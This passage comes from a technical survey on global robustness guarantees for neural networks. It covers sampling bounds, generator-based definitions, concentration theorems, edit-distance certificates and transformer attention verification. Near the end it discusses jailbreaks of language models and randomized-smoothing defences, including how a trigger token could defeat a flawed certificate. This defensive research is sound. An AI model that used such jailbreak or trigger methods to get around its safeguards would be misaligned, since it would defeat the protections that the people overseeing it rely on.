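| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 272,000 | PGD | 4.5 / 133 | 42 of 50 |
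| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 9.5 million | PGD | 39 / 308 | 47 of 50 |

The bounds held in 211 of 230 runs, and the 19 failures (8%) are more than the 1% the theory allows. Blohm and colleagues suggest that unrepresentative validation data explain most of the failures in two groups of runs. Without those groups, 5 of 180 runs failed (2.8%), but they chose which groups to exclude after seeing the results, so the 8% figure is fairer. Some failures may be noise in the check itself, because at the highest threshold only about 100 test images may count, and two bad ones are enough to exceed a 1% limit.

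According to the abstract, the method characterises robustness better than other sampling approaches, but the experiments compare it only with held-out images. The comparison with formal verifiers is mostly about scale. Marabou was too slow for repeated runs, and no global solver has handled a network close to the size of VGG11, which has 9.5 million parameters.

The VGG11 runs used only PGD. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) points out that a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. PGD can overestimate the distance to the nearest one, so the PGD results bound only how often PGD itself would succeed on new inputs. Blohm and colleagues define robustness relative to the oracle and say that a better oracle can be substituted. auto_LiRPA doesn't overestimate the distance, because every distance recorded with it is a proven radius.

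### Random neighbours instead of the worst one

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) defines tower robustness as the probability that the network classifies x′ correctly when x comes from the data distribution and x′ is a random neighbour in the ε-ball around x. In effect, this is accuracy on slightly noisy images. The name comes from the tower law, which says that averaging the averages within groups gives the overall average.

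They first test each image separately. An exact binomial test decides whether the share of misclassified neighbours is at most t, with an error probability of at most α. For t = α = 0.1, an image passes if 22 random neighbours are all classified correctly, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1. If a share P of the images passes, the lower bound on tower robustness is

(1 − t) · (P − α) / (1 + α)

Even if every image passes, this bound is only about 74% at t = α = 0.1. The derivation contains a sign error. The last denominator should be 1 − α, which raises the maximum to 90%, so the published bound is valid but looser than necessary. The bound also doesn't account for error in P, which comes from 10,000 test images and could be off by more than a percentage point.

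Mu and Lim compared six training methods on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a method that trains on the worst of many random perturbations had the highest lower bound, just over 90.6%, followed by ordinary adversarial training at slightly above 80%. Both figures exceed 74%, so they must come from smaller values of t and α than the default of 0.1. A network trained for formal certification had one of the lowest bounds.

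The best certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues report at the same radius is 35.84%. Mu and Lim defend their measure by arguing that certified accuracy doesn't show how common adversarial examples are among the remaining inputs, and that the expected number of mistakes is what matters in practice. Their argument is reasonable for sensor noise. But if the aim is only to estimate the average error rate, it is simpler to draw one random neighbour for each of 10,000 images and count the errors, which gives the average to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

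### Counting very rare violations

In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) define the local risk of an input x as the share of the ball around x where the class changes. Their cumulative robustness function R(t) is the probability that a random input has a local risk of at most t. Plotting R(t) shows how robustness varies with the tolerance t, so nobody has to choose t in advance.

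The values of t can be as small as 10⁻¹⁵. A computer that tested a million random neighbours per second would need about 32 years to hit one such violation. Multi-level splitting avoids the wait by approaching the violation in stages:

1. Draw 200 random neighbours of x and measure how close each is to changing the class.
2. Keep the closest 10%, and set the level so that only these pass it.
3. Use them as starting points for random walks that never fall back below the level, until there are 200 points again.
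4. Repeat until the level reaches an actual change of class.

Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so about 15 rounds reach 10⁻¹⁵.

Running splitting on every input would take too long, so Li and colleagues run it on only some of them. For the rest, they treat the score margin under small random perturbations as close to normally distributed, because its change is roughly a weighted sum of many independent pixel changes. They make a rough estimate of the local risk from the mean and spread of the margin over 200 neighbours, then correct it with a straight-line fit to the splitting results. The combined method is called ACE.

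The experiment used a classifier that sorts handwritten characters into 50 classes, with about two hours of computing per method and 30 repetitions. The table shows R(t), with the standard deviation across repetitions in brackets.

| Method | Inputs tested | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 25 | 96.7% (4.5) | no violations found | no violations found |
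| Splitting on every input | 70 | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
| ACE, splitting on 60 inputs | 800 | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

ACE gives the steadiest estimates, but that doesn't prove them correct, because nobody knows the true values at 10⁻¹⁵. The usual sample-size formula accounts for the random choice of inputs but not for errors in the straight-line fit, so the curves are estimates rather than certificates.

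About a quarter of the characters have a local risk above 10⁻¹⁵, so each of them has adversarial examples in its ball, and for many of them random testing would never find one. Li and colleagues argue that tolerating a small t is reasonable because defences such as randomized smoothing can neutralise rare violations. This works only if the deployed system uses such a defence, because without the vote among noisy copies of the input, the rare failures remain.

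### Sampling from a generative model

Every method so far needs a distribution to sample from. Blohm and colleagues add random noise to validation images, and Li and colleagues use a program that draws new characters in a human-like way. Using a generative model to specify global robustness is an older idea. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) start from the goal that a classifier should be correct on every real-life image of a category and on every perturbation of those images. Since nobody can list all real-life images, they replace them with the outputs of a generative model, a network G that turns a vector of random noise into an image.

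For each class c they take a generator G_c that produces images of that class. A classifier C is robust with parameters ε and δ if, for every class c,

Pr( C(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ within ε of z ) ≥ 1 − δ

where z is random noise. Here ε limits the change in the noise and not in the pixels, and δ is a probability. A small change in z might thicken or tilt a stroke, which can change many pixels at once. The definition assumes that the generator produces varied and realistic images, and that similar noise gives similar images.

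Checking the definition means running a local verifier on the generator and classifier together for thousands of noise vectors. Fijalkow and Gupta estimate that each check takes from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, so 10,000 checks would take days or weeks. They instead searched for violations, which they found in less than a minute, and measured plain accuracy on generated digits:

| Classifier | Test set | Generator trained on MNIST | Generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits |
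|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 99.79% | 98.89% | 92.82% |
| Large, standard training | 99.80% | 99.38% | 93.80% |
| Large, trained on altered digits | 99.84% | 99.25% | 97.66% |

The last column distinguishes these classifiers, while the test set barely does. But the choice of generator changes the large standard classifier's error rate tenfold, from 0.62% to 6.20%. Fijalkow and Gupta argue that the dependence on the generator can be small, because two generators trained on separate halves of a larger digit dataset gave similar results. That shows the results are stable across different training images from the same source, but it doesn't help when the source is too narrow.

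The generator's mistakes also limit the guarantee. Five people looked at 100 generated digits, and four of the images were unrecognisable or showed the wrong digit. If about 4% of samples have no correct answer, this method can't show that a classifier errs on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. A definition that only requires the class to stay the same avoids this problem because it needs no labels. Under either definition, images that the generator never produces don't affect the result.

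*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) later proposed averaging a radius over generated images. The radius for each image is the gap between the softmax probabilities of the correct class and its closest rival, multiplied by √(π/2), or about 1.25. The paper presents the mean as a certified lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example. The score agrees well with attack-based rankings of 17 CIFAR-10 models and takes up to 2,000 times less computing. But it can't be a certified distance for an arbitrary network. For example, a classifier with scores 1,000x and 0 has a probability gap of almost 1 at x = 0.01, which gives a score of 1.25, although the decision boundary is only 0.01 away. The score is better seen as a fast way to rank networks.

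### When the inputs change

A sampling guarantee applies to the distribution that supplied the samples, and Blohm and colleagues work out how fast it weakens when the real inputs differ. They measure the difference by the total variation distance Λ, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. If m is the minimum share of confident inputs, the limit p/m becomes

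(p + Λ) / (m − Λ)

With p = 0.0001 and m = 0.01, the limit is 1% when Λ = 0, 12% when Λ = 0.001, and more than 100% when Λ = 0.005. A shift that affects half a percent of inputs therefore leaves no guarantee.

Taken literally, the theorem does not apply to the experiments by Blohm and colleagues. Digital images have whole-step pixel values and images with Gaussian noise almost never do, so the two distributions have the largest possible distance, Λ = 1. The proof depends only on the distributions of the distances and confidences, which may differ much less between clean and noisy images, but nobody has bounded that difference. The evidence that the guarantee carries over to clean images is therefore the test on held-out data, which mostly succeeded.

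### Attackers don't choose at random

The methods differ in what they leave to chance:

| Method | Input | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Global solvers | Every input | Every neighbour |
| Blohm and colleagues | Random | The nearest violation that the oracle can find |
| Fijalkow and Gupta | Random generator noise | Every nearby noise vector |
| Li and colleagues | Random | Random, with the rate of violations measured |
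| Mu and Lim | Random | Random |

Sampling the neighbour at random weakens the guarantee most in high dimensions. Suppose a score adds up all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image with equal weights. Random changes of up to ε per value mostly cancel, so the score typically moves by about 32ε. An attacker can raise every value by ε and move the score by 3,072ε, 96 times as far. A network can therefore classify almost every random neighbour correctly while an attacker immediately finds one that it misclassifies.

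*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares random sampling with a verifier in the search for circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour. Each circuit's output had to stay close to the original network's over a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Circuits accepted after random sampling were substantially less robust than those accepted by the verifier, which used a twin-network encoding. The verified circuits were all robust and about the same size, but took longer to find.

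*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) supports the weaker guarantee, pointing out that worst-case robustness can reduce accuracy and require arbitrarily many training examples. For some classes of problems, a network can instead be correct on all but a tiny share of an input's neighbours with almost no loss of accuracy and no more training data than ordinary learning needs. This helps a designer who worries more about random faults than about attackers.

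Blohm and colleagues search for the worst neighbour of each starting input, but they still choose the starting inputs at random. Suppose only 3 in 10,000 typical inputs are vulnerable. An attacker who has a copy of the network and can draw typical inputs would find a vulnerable one after about 3,300 tries on average, and could then submit it. An attacker who isn't limited to typical inputs can start anywhere in the domain, including regions about which the sample provides no information.

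## Does a guarantee over every possible image say anything useful?

A global proof covers the inputs that random sampling misses, which for image classifiers are nearly the whole domain. The proof's usefulness depends on which images the system may receive and whether small pixel changes preserve what an image shows.

### Most possible images are noise

If we choose each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the result looks like coloured static and belongs to no class. Fewer than one such image in a million has an average value outside the range from 0.474 to 0.526. Photographs of snow or the night sky fall well outside that range, and so do many ordinary photographs.

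Nearly all the pairs that a global guarantee constrains consist of two noise images. Li and colleagues decided against sampling evenly from the whole input space because the violations they found might not be meaningful images.

Noise images can also weaken the guarantee for real images, because a global bound must hold for the worst input. This may be why some of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's bounds exceeded the margin of every image in the dataset.

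### Why cover the noise anyway?

An attacker who alters the pixels of a real image creates a pair in which at least one image is real. A global proof covers every such pair without a list or model of the real images. As a by-product, it also covers pairs of noise images. Excluding them would require defining which images are real, and a mistake in that definition would leave a gap that an attacker could use.

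Datasets are a poor guide to where to draw that line. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that dataset creators clean and standardise their data, which excludes many images that people could still label. MNIST digits, for example, are centred and straightened.

The objection about noise mostly doesn't apply to controllers with few inputs. Nearly every combination of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs describes an encounter that could happen, and the original lookup table supplies an advisory to compare with. The radius ε also has a physical meaning, such as an error of 60 feet in the measured distance. Tables of personal data fall between controllers and images. They allow impossible records, such as one that marks a person as elderly but gives a young age. Izza and Marques-Silva suggest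 excluding these records with explicit constraints, but nobody has comparable constraints that separate photographs from noise.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, make a similar distinction between the components of a self-driving car. They argue that robustness at individual points provides no evidence that the whole system is robust. In their view, vision networks may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety, while engineers could in principle formulate such properties for planning components. Faster verifiers would not change this judgement, because it is about what to specify.

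### A small change can alter the right answer

Robustness to small changes is desirable only if those changes don't change the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues show an MNIST image of a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A network that still answers "3" is robust to this change but wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an image altered so that its true class changes but the network's answer stays the same.

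Tramèr and colleagues produced these images automatically by searching for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered the test digit to resemble it, keeping the change within a fixed distance. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them gave the digit the same new label.

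| Alteration | Share that changed people's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automatic, ℓ∞ distance 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ distance 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, ℓ∞ distance 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ distance 0.4 | 88% |

They also tested a network with a proven accuracy of 87% at ℓ∞ radius 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that distance, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the certified balls contained digits of other classes.

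Training for robustness made this failure more common. On automatically generated examples at distance 0.4 that changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, while five robust networks agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Networks that were more robust to ℓ∞ changes agreed with people less often. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found no method that improved resistance to these examples while preserving robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

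A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as classifying the images. If every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, we could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

The evidence is weaker for photographs at the usual radii. An ℓ2 change of 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird recognisable. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people. Both changes are much larger than the radii in most certificates. At 8/255, the objection is mainly a reason to check what a larger ball contains before increasing ε.

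Verifiers can also report violations that people wouldn't consider mistakes. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for one MNIST network at ℓ∞ radius 0.03. By their count, the network's new answer was reasonable in 79 of 695 cases (11%), such as a 0 that also looked like a 6. The share was about 6% for a CIFAR-10 network. They then used other networks to list the acceptable labels for each MNIST image and set the verifier to allow any of them, which raised the number of certified images from 294 to 307 out of 993.

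A small distance limit also excludes many changes that preserve an image's meaning. On the digits that Fijalkow and Gupta generated from rotated, sheared and shifted examples, a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks scored 93.17%, about the same as their ordinary networks.

### Do adversarial examples follow from geometry?

Several theorems use concentration of measure, the tendency of points in a high-dimensional space to lie near the boundary of any large set, to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable. For example, suppose a classifier calls an image "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. An attacker can change the average by t by changing all n values by t, which is an ℓ2 change of t√n. The average of a random image typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.29/√n, so its distance to the boundary is about 0.29 however large n is. For CIFAR-10, opposite corners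 of the input cube are 55 apart, yet 95% of random images are within about 0.57 of the boundary.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove that no classifier on the cube can do much better if the classes are spread out. Their theorem has three assumptions:

1. The images of class c follow a probability density on the unit cube with a finite maximum U_c. An even spread over the whole cube has density 1.
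2. The classifier assigns exactly one class to every point of the cube.
3. It assigns class c to at most half of the cube's volume. At most one class can break this condition.

Take a random image x from class c. With probability at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

either the classifier misclassifies x, or some point within ℓ2 distance ε of x receives a different class. (The published formula has 2πε² in the exponent, but the inequality it rests on gives πε².)

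The proof starts from the points that the classifier doesn't assign to c, which fill at least half of the cube. An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower limit on how much a set grows when we add every point within ε of it. Here it implies that the enlarged set fills at least 1 − exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. An image of class c is safe only if it lies outside this set, in a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The density of class c is at most U_c, so the probability that an image of class c is safe is at most U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

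If ten classes are each spread evenly over a separate tenth of the cube, then U_c = 10. At ε = 1, at least 93% of the images in each class that satisfies the third assumption are misclassified or have an adversarial example. In a CIFAR-10 image, every value can change by about 4.6 steps out of 255 when ε = 1.

Real images are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Suppose each value in an image, given the earlier ones, is confined to 90% of its range. The class would then fill at most 0.9³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, of the cube, so U_c would be at least 10¹⁴⁰. The formula then gives a negative number for every ε up to about 10, which is equivalent to changing every value by 46 steps. At smaller radii the theorem is still true, but it doesn't rule out a perfectly robust classifier.

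It is also weak for the ℓ∞ norm, where the formula is negative at ε = 8/255 even when U_c = 1. No strong result is possible, because a classifier that only checks whether one input value is above 0.5 has only about 6% of the cube within 8/255 of its decision boundary.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises similar results for spheres and balls. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) overstates the results for the cube when it says this line of work shows that adversarial examples always exist in high dimensions, even for arbitrarily small ε. The ℓ2 formula doesn't contain n, so a higher dimension makes ε smaller only relative to the size of the cube, and the conclusion still depends on U_c.

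Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST images, replacing each pixel with a square of identical pixels. They prove that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the ℓ2 change needed to fool every classifier. Since the ℓ2 length of the images doubles too, the problem becomes no harder. They also compared MNIST images of 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have about as many values, and found the CIFAR-10 classifier far more vulnerable. They attribute this to the greater variety within CIFAR-10 classes, which lowers U_c, but shortcomings of the networks they trained could also explain some or all of the difference.

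*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives a result in the other direction, proving that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts most of its probability into a small volume. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how much concentration of measure limits robustness on real datasets and concluded that these limits don't fully explain why existing classifiers are vulnerable.

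### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The last column is half the smallest distance between training images with different labels, which is the largest radius at which a classifier could label all of them correctly and robustly.

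| Dataset | Usual ε | Between training images | Between test and training images | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figures leave out three of its 73,257 training images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet contained a few similar cases.

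Leino and colleagues showed that if a network is robust at two inputs with different classes, those inputs must be more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues proved a converse, that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest image is correct on every image and robust at radius r. This is because moving an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

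If this classifier abstains wherever it can't certify radius r, it is also globally robust at 2r, and it answers every image correctly as long as the classes are more than 2r apart. The classes in the CIFAR-10 training images are far enough apart to allow certified radii up to about 27/255 and global robustness up to about 54/255 with 100% accuracy. The best certified accuracy on test images at 8/255 is about 36%, and the distances between the classes don't explain the shortfall. Yang and colleagues attribute it to training methods, which either fail to keep the scores smooth around the data or don't generalise well to new images.

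The measurements limit this conclusion in several ways:

- They concern samples, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the full distributions may come closer together. They expect such close pairs to be rare, since none appeared between the training and test sets.
- The classifier in the proof knows every image of each class. In practice, a new image can be far from the other classes and even farther from the training images of its own class, as *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out, so the nearest training image may have the wrong label.
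- Distance between classes is only part of what makes a dataset difficult. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes led to different robust accuracies.
- The distances use ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees an ℓ2 distance of only 0.212, which would allow a radius of 27/255, below the 36/255 common in ℓ2 certificates. The true ℓ2 distances are probably much larger, but the table doesn't give them.

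The study by Tramèr and colleagues raises a more serious problem. MNIST training digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so a classifier could be robust at radius 0.3 around each one. But people saw a different digit in 21% of the images that were automatically altered at that distance. A classifier that is robust at the original digit must mislabel such an altered image or, if it has an abstain label, abstain. The dataset contains no such pairs, so ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal these failures.

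Melis and colleagues certified 93.98% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3. If 21% of all test images have a digit of another class within that radius, at least 15% are certified despite having one. For those images, raising certified accuracy makes the network worse at reading digits that people can read. Such pairs of digits also limit global robustness. If two images lie within ε of each other and have different true classes, a globally robust network with an abstain label can answer at most one of them correctly, however it is trained.

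### Which inputs does each remedy leave unprotected?

The second assumption of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem is that the classifier gives every point a class, and abstaining removes it. They point out that an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. The proof works unchanged if we treat abstention as another class, so for spread-out data the attacker can almost always force a different answer or a refusal.

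Leino and colleagues' rule abstains near decision boundaries, but a classifier could also abstain far from the data. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could answer only within 8/255 of a training image and give that image's label. Since training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, it would be globally robust for every ε below about 38/255. It would abstain on almost every noise image, but also on almost every new photograph, since few are that close to a training image. Widening the region around each training image would let it classify more photographs, but the regions of different classes would move closer together and the guarantee would hold only for smaller ε. Neither kind of abstention protects against an altered digit that remains in the region of its original class.

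A guarantee with a confidence threshold doesn't cover pairs in which both inputs fall below the threshold, and the symmetric form also leaves out pairs in which only one does. The uncovered pairs may include most real images, because the threshold has to be high enough for the guarantee to hold even for the least stable noise pattern. If the system acts on answers below the threshold, the people whose images are hard to classify bear most of the risk.

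Restricting the domain focuses the proof on inputs that matter, but the guarantee then doesn't cover relevant inputs that the description of the domain misses. Domains defined by generators or simulated cameras both miss some of these inputs.

Li and colleagues want the input distribution to exclude images near the borders between the true classes, so that each perturbed image still has one right label. This makes the robustness condition sensible and keeps most invariance-based examples out of the test. But it also excludes digits that could be either a 0 or a 6, and a system that reads handwriting will receive such digits.

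## What would global robustness mean for a language model?

Robustness guarantees for images rely on small pixel changes not changing the content. Text has no comparable measure of distance, because changing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewording it completely can preserve it. A definition of global robustness for a language model therefore has to first specify which texts count as close to each other.

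### A finite domain

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, and we can treat the highest-scoring token as the predicted class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, prompts of 1,000 tokens. This number is finite, so in principle a program could settle any question about the model by running it on every prompt. In practice, this is infeasible even for ten-token prompts, of which there are about 10⁴⁷.

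The chain argument also applies to language models. If no single-token replacement could change the predicted token for any prompt of a given length, the model would predict the same token after every prompt of that length.

### Which texts are near each other?

Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe" are one edit apart, but they need opposite answers to the question of whether to cross, so a model that kept its answer after every small edit would be faulty. "You can now cross the bridge without danger" means the same as the first sentence but is more than 20 edits away from it. Counting word edits has the same problem, since inserting "not" turns "you may share this file" into a prohibition.

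Synonym swaps preserve meaning better than edits do, but small shifts add up. A hotel reviewer might replace "inexpensive" with "cheap", and "cheap" with "shoddy". A classifier that is stable under each swap must give the inexpensive hotel and the shoddy one the same rating. Unlike edits, synonym swaps can't turn every text into every other, so the classifier doesn't have to give every text the same rating. If we sort the vocabulary into separate groups of synonyms, a program can replace each word with a fixed member of its group before the model reads the text. This makes the classifier globally robust to swaps within groups without verification, but it can no longer tell the words in a group apart.

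Measuring distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, lets us use the tools for images. However, nearly every point in a ball around an embedding corresponds to no token. *The King is Naked* (2021) points out that no combination of linguistic rules can describe stability over such a ball. If the ball is too small to reach another token's embedding, a certificate covers only the original text. If it is larger, it may include words of opposite meaning, because words such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings.

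Robustness to paraphrase is closest to what people want, but paraphrase has no formal definition that a verifier could use. *The King is Naked* proposes rules that generate acceptable rewordings and calls a model semantically robust in general if it is stable when a rule is applied to a test set. In this report's terms, that is still local robustness at selected inputs.

Requiring stability across all inputs is clearly right in one case, when the inputs are different ways of splitting the same text into consecutive pieces. A four-letter word has eight possible splits, and the number grows exponentially with length. A program called a tokeniser always picks the same one. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, report that models are mostly robust to unusual splits of English but much more sensitive in languages that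 the tokeniser breaks into many pieces. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models without instruction training couldn't continue a text sensibly when it was split into single characters, while instruction-tuned versions mostly could. Both results come from samples of inputs, and a user who can only type text cannot produce these unusual splits.

### Listing every edit

A verifier can try every small change to a short text. A text of m characters from an alphabet of v characters has at most (2m + 1)·v texts one edit away. For m = 200 and v = 60, that is 24,060 texts, and two edits give several hundred million.

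Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, replace the list with a Lipschitz constant for edit distance. Their classifiers turn each character into a vector, slide one filter along the sequence, apply ReLUs and add up the results over all positions. The bound has three factors:

1. One edit changes the sequence of vectors by at most the length of the longest character vector, or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
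2. The filter multiplies this change by at most the sum of the norms of its parts, because each character affects as many outputs as the filter has positions.
3. The gap between two class scores then changes by at most the norm of the difference between their final weights.

Each edit can change the gap by at most this product, whatever the length of the text. Dividing a text's gap by the product gives the number of edits that are guaranteed not to change the prediction. Abad Rocamora and colleagues train the network with the layers' constants fixed at 1. For each dataset, the table shows the variant that certified the most texts at one edit. The exact figures come from trying every edit.

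| Dataset | Accuracy | Robust to one edit (exact) | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics of news items) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (longer film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

On AG-News, a certificate took about 0.01 seconds to compute, compared with 29 seconds for the list. On SST-2 validation data, the same architecture reached 86% to 89% accuracy with ordinary training but only 63% to 67% with the constraint. Always giving the same answer would score about 56%.

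This method gives a global guarantee if the classifier abstains on every text it can't certify at one edit. By the midpoint argument, any two texts that it assigns to different classes are then at least three edits apart. The guarantee covers every possible text, including gibberish. It suits classifying news by topic, since changing a single letter rarely changes the topic. If the task is to decide whether the bridge is safe, the same guarantee would force the classifier to get one of the two sentences wrong or to abstain.

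Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why the method doesn't yet cover transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The tokeniser has no known Lipschitz constant, and changing one letter can alter several tokens. Transformers that read single characters perform poorly on some classification tasks. Standard transformers have no global Lipschitz constant.

### Voting on incomplete prompts

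Randomized smoothing needs no access to a model's internals, so researchers have applied it to large language models. Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce content it should refuse.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep k of a prompt's N tokens at random and hide the others from the model. They repeat this many times and take a majority vote between "refuse" and "comply". The system's own instructions are always kept. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a random selection misses all of them with probability

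ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Those votes can't change. The attacker can flip at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes, so if a share p chose "refuse" on the original prompt, the decision is safe when

p − (1 − ρ) > ½

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the attacker replaces one. If the model sees 70 of them, ρ is 0.3, so even a unanimous vote for "refuse" guarantees only 30% for "refuse" after the attack. The condition can hold only if the model sees fewer than half of the tokens. If it sees 10, a nearly unanimous vote can survive up to six replacements.

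Cheng and colleagues report a median certified radius of eight tokens for Llama-3-8B with 70% of the tokens visible, but this radius isn't proven. Their proof derives the condition above, but their theorem and algorithm use a weaker one. For example, a model might comply whenever it sees one trigger token. On a 100-token prompt without the trigger, every vote is "refuse", so the published condition certifies that replacing any one token won't change the result. But an attacker who replaces one token with the trigger changes 70% of the votes to "comply".

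The measured results don't depend on that error. The defence reduced the success rate of a strong automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, the model scored 67.9% with 70% of the tokens visible, 62.4% with 40% and 34.2% with 10%. The correct condition therefore gives a useful radius only in settings where the model can barely answer questions.

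Other certificates make narrower claims. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in copies of the prompt and takes a vote over the model's responses. Its proof assumes that changing a certain number of characters always disables an attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows the attack to survive with a small probability, which is still an assumption about the attacker. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids such assumptions by searching for the worst model that would fit the observed votes. This search is a knapsack problem, in which the attacker has a limited budget and takes the most valuable items first. The paper certifies the probability that the model doesn't output "sure", but a model can comply without using that word. *CluCERT* (2025) filters a prompt before certifying it and counts changes in the filtered text, so its radius doesn't directly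 apply to edits of what the user typed.

Each of these certificates covers a ball around one prompt, and by the earlier covering argument, certifying all prompts this way is impossible. A system could instead certify each prompt as it arrives and abstain when certification fails, but Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 samples to compute their bounds, and drawing that many for every message would take an enormous amount of computation.

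### Certifying one attention head

Verifiers can also look inside a transformer. Its central component is the attention head. At one position in the text, the head compares a vector called the query with a vector for each available token, the key, by multiplying them. This gives a score sⱼ for each token j. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. If hⱼ is the part of token j's value that matters to the question, for example its effect on the gap between two possible next words, the head contributes

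φ = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)·hⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows that the worst case is easy to compute if each token can change only to alternatives on a list. The reason is that φ is at least some level λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)·(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0

With a fixed query, each term depends on one position, so we can choose the best alternative for each position separately. For 100 positions with ten alternatives each, this takes 1,000 evaluations for each value of λ instead of 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Raising λ until the sum can no longer reach 0 gives the exact maximum. If the query's own token can also change, we repeat this for each of its alternatives.

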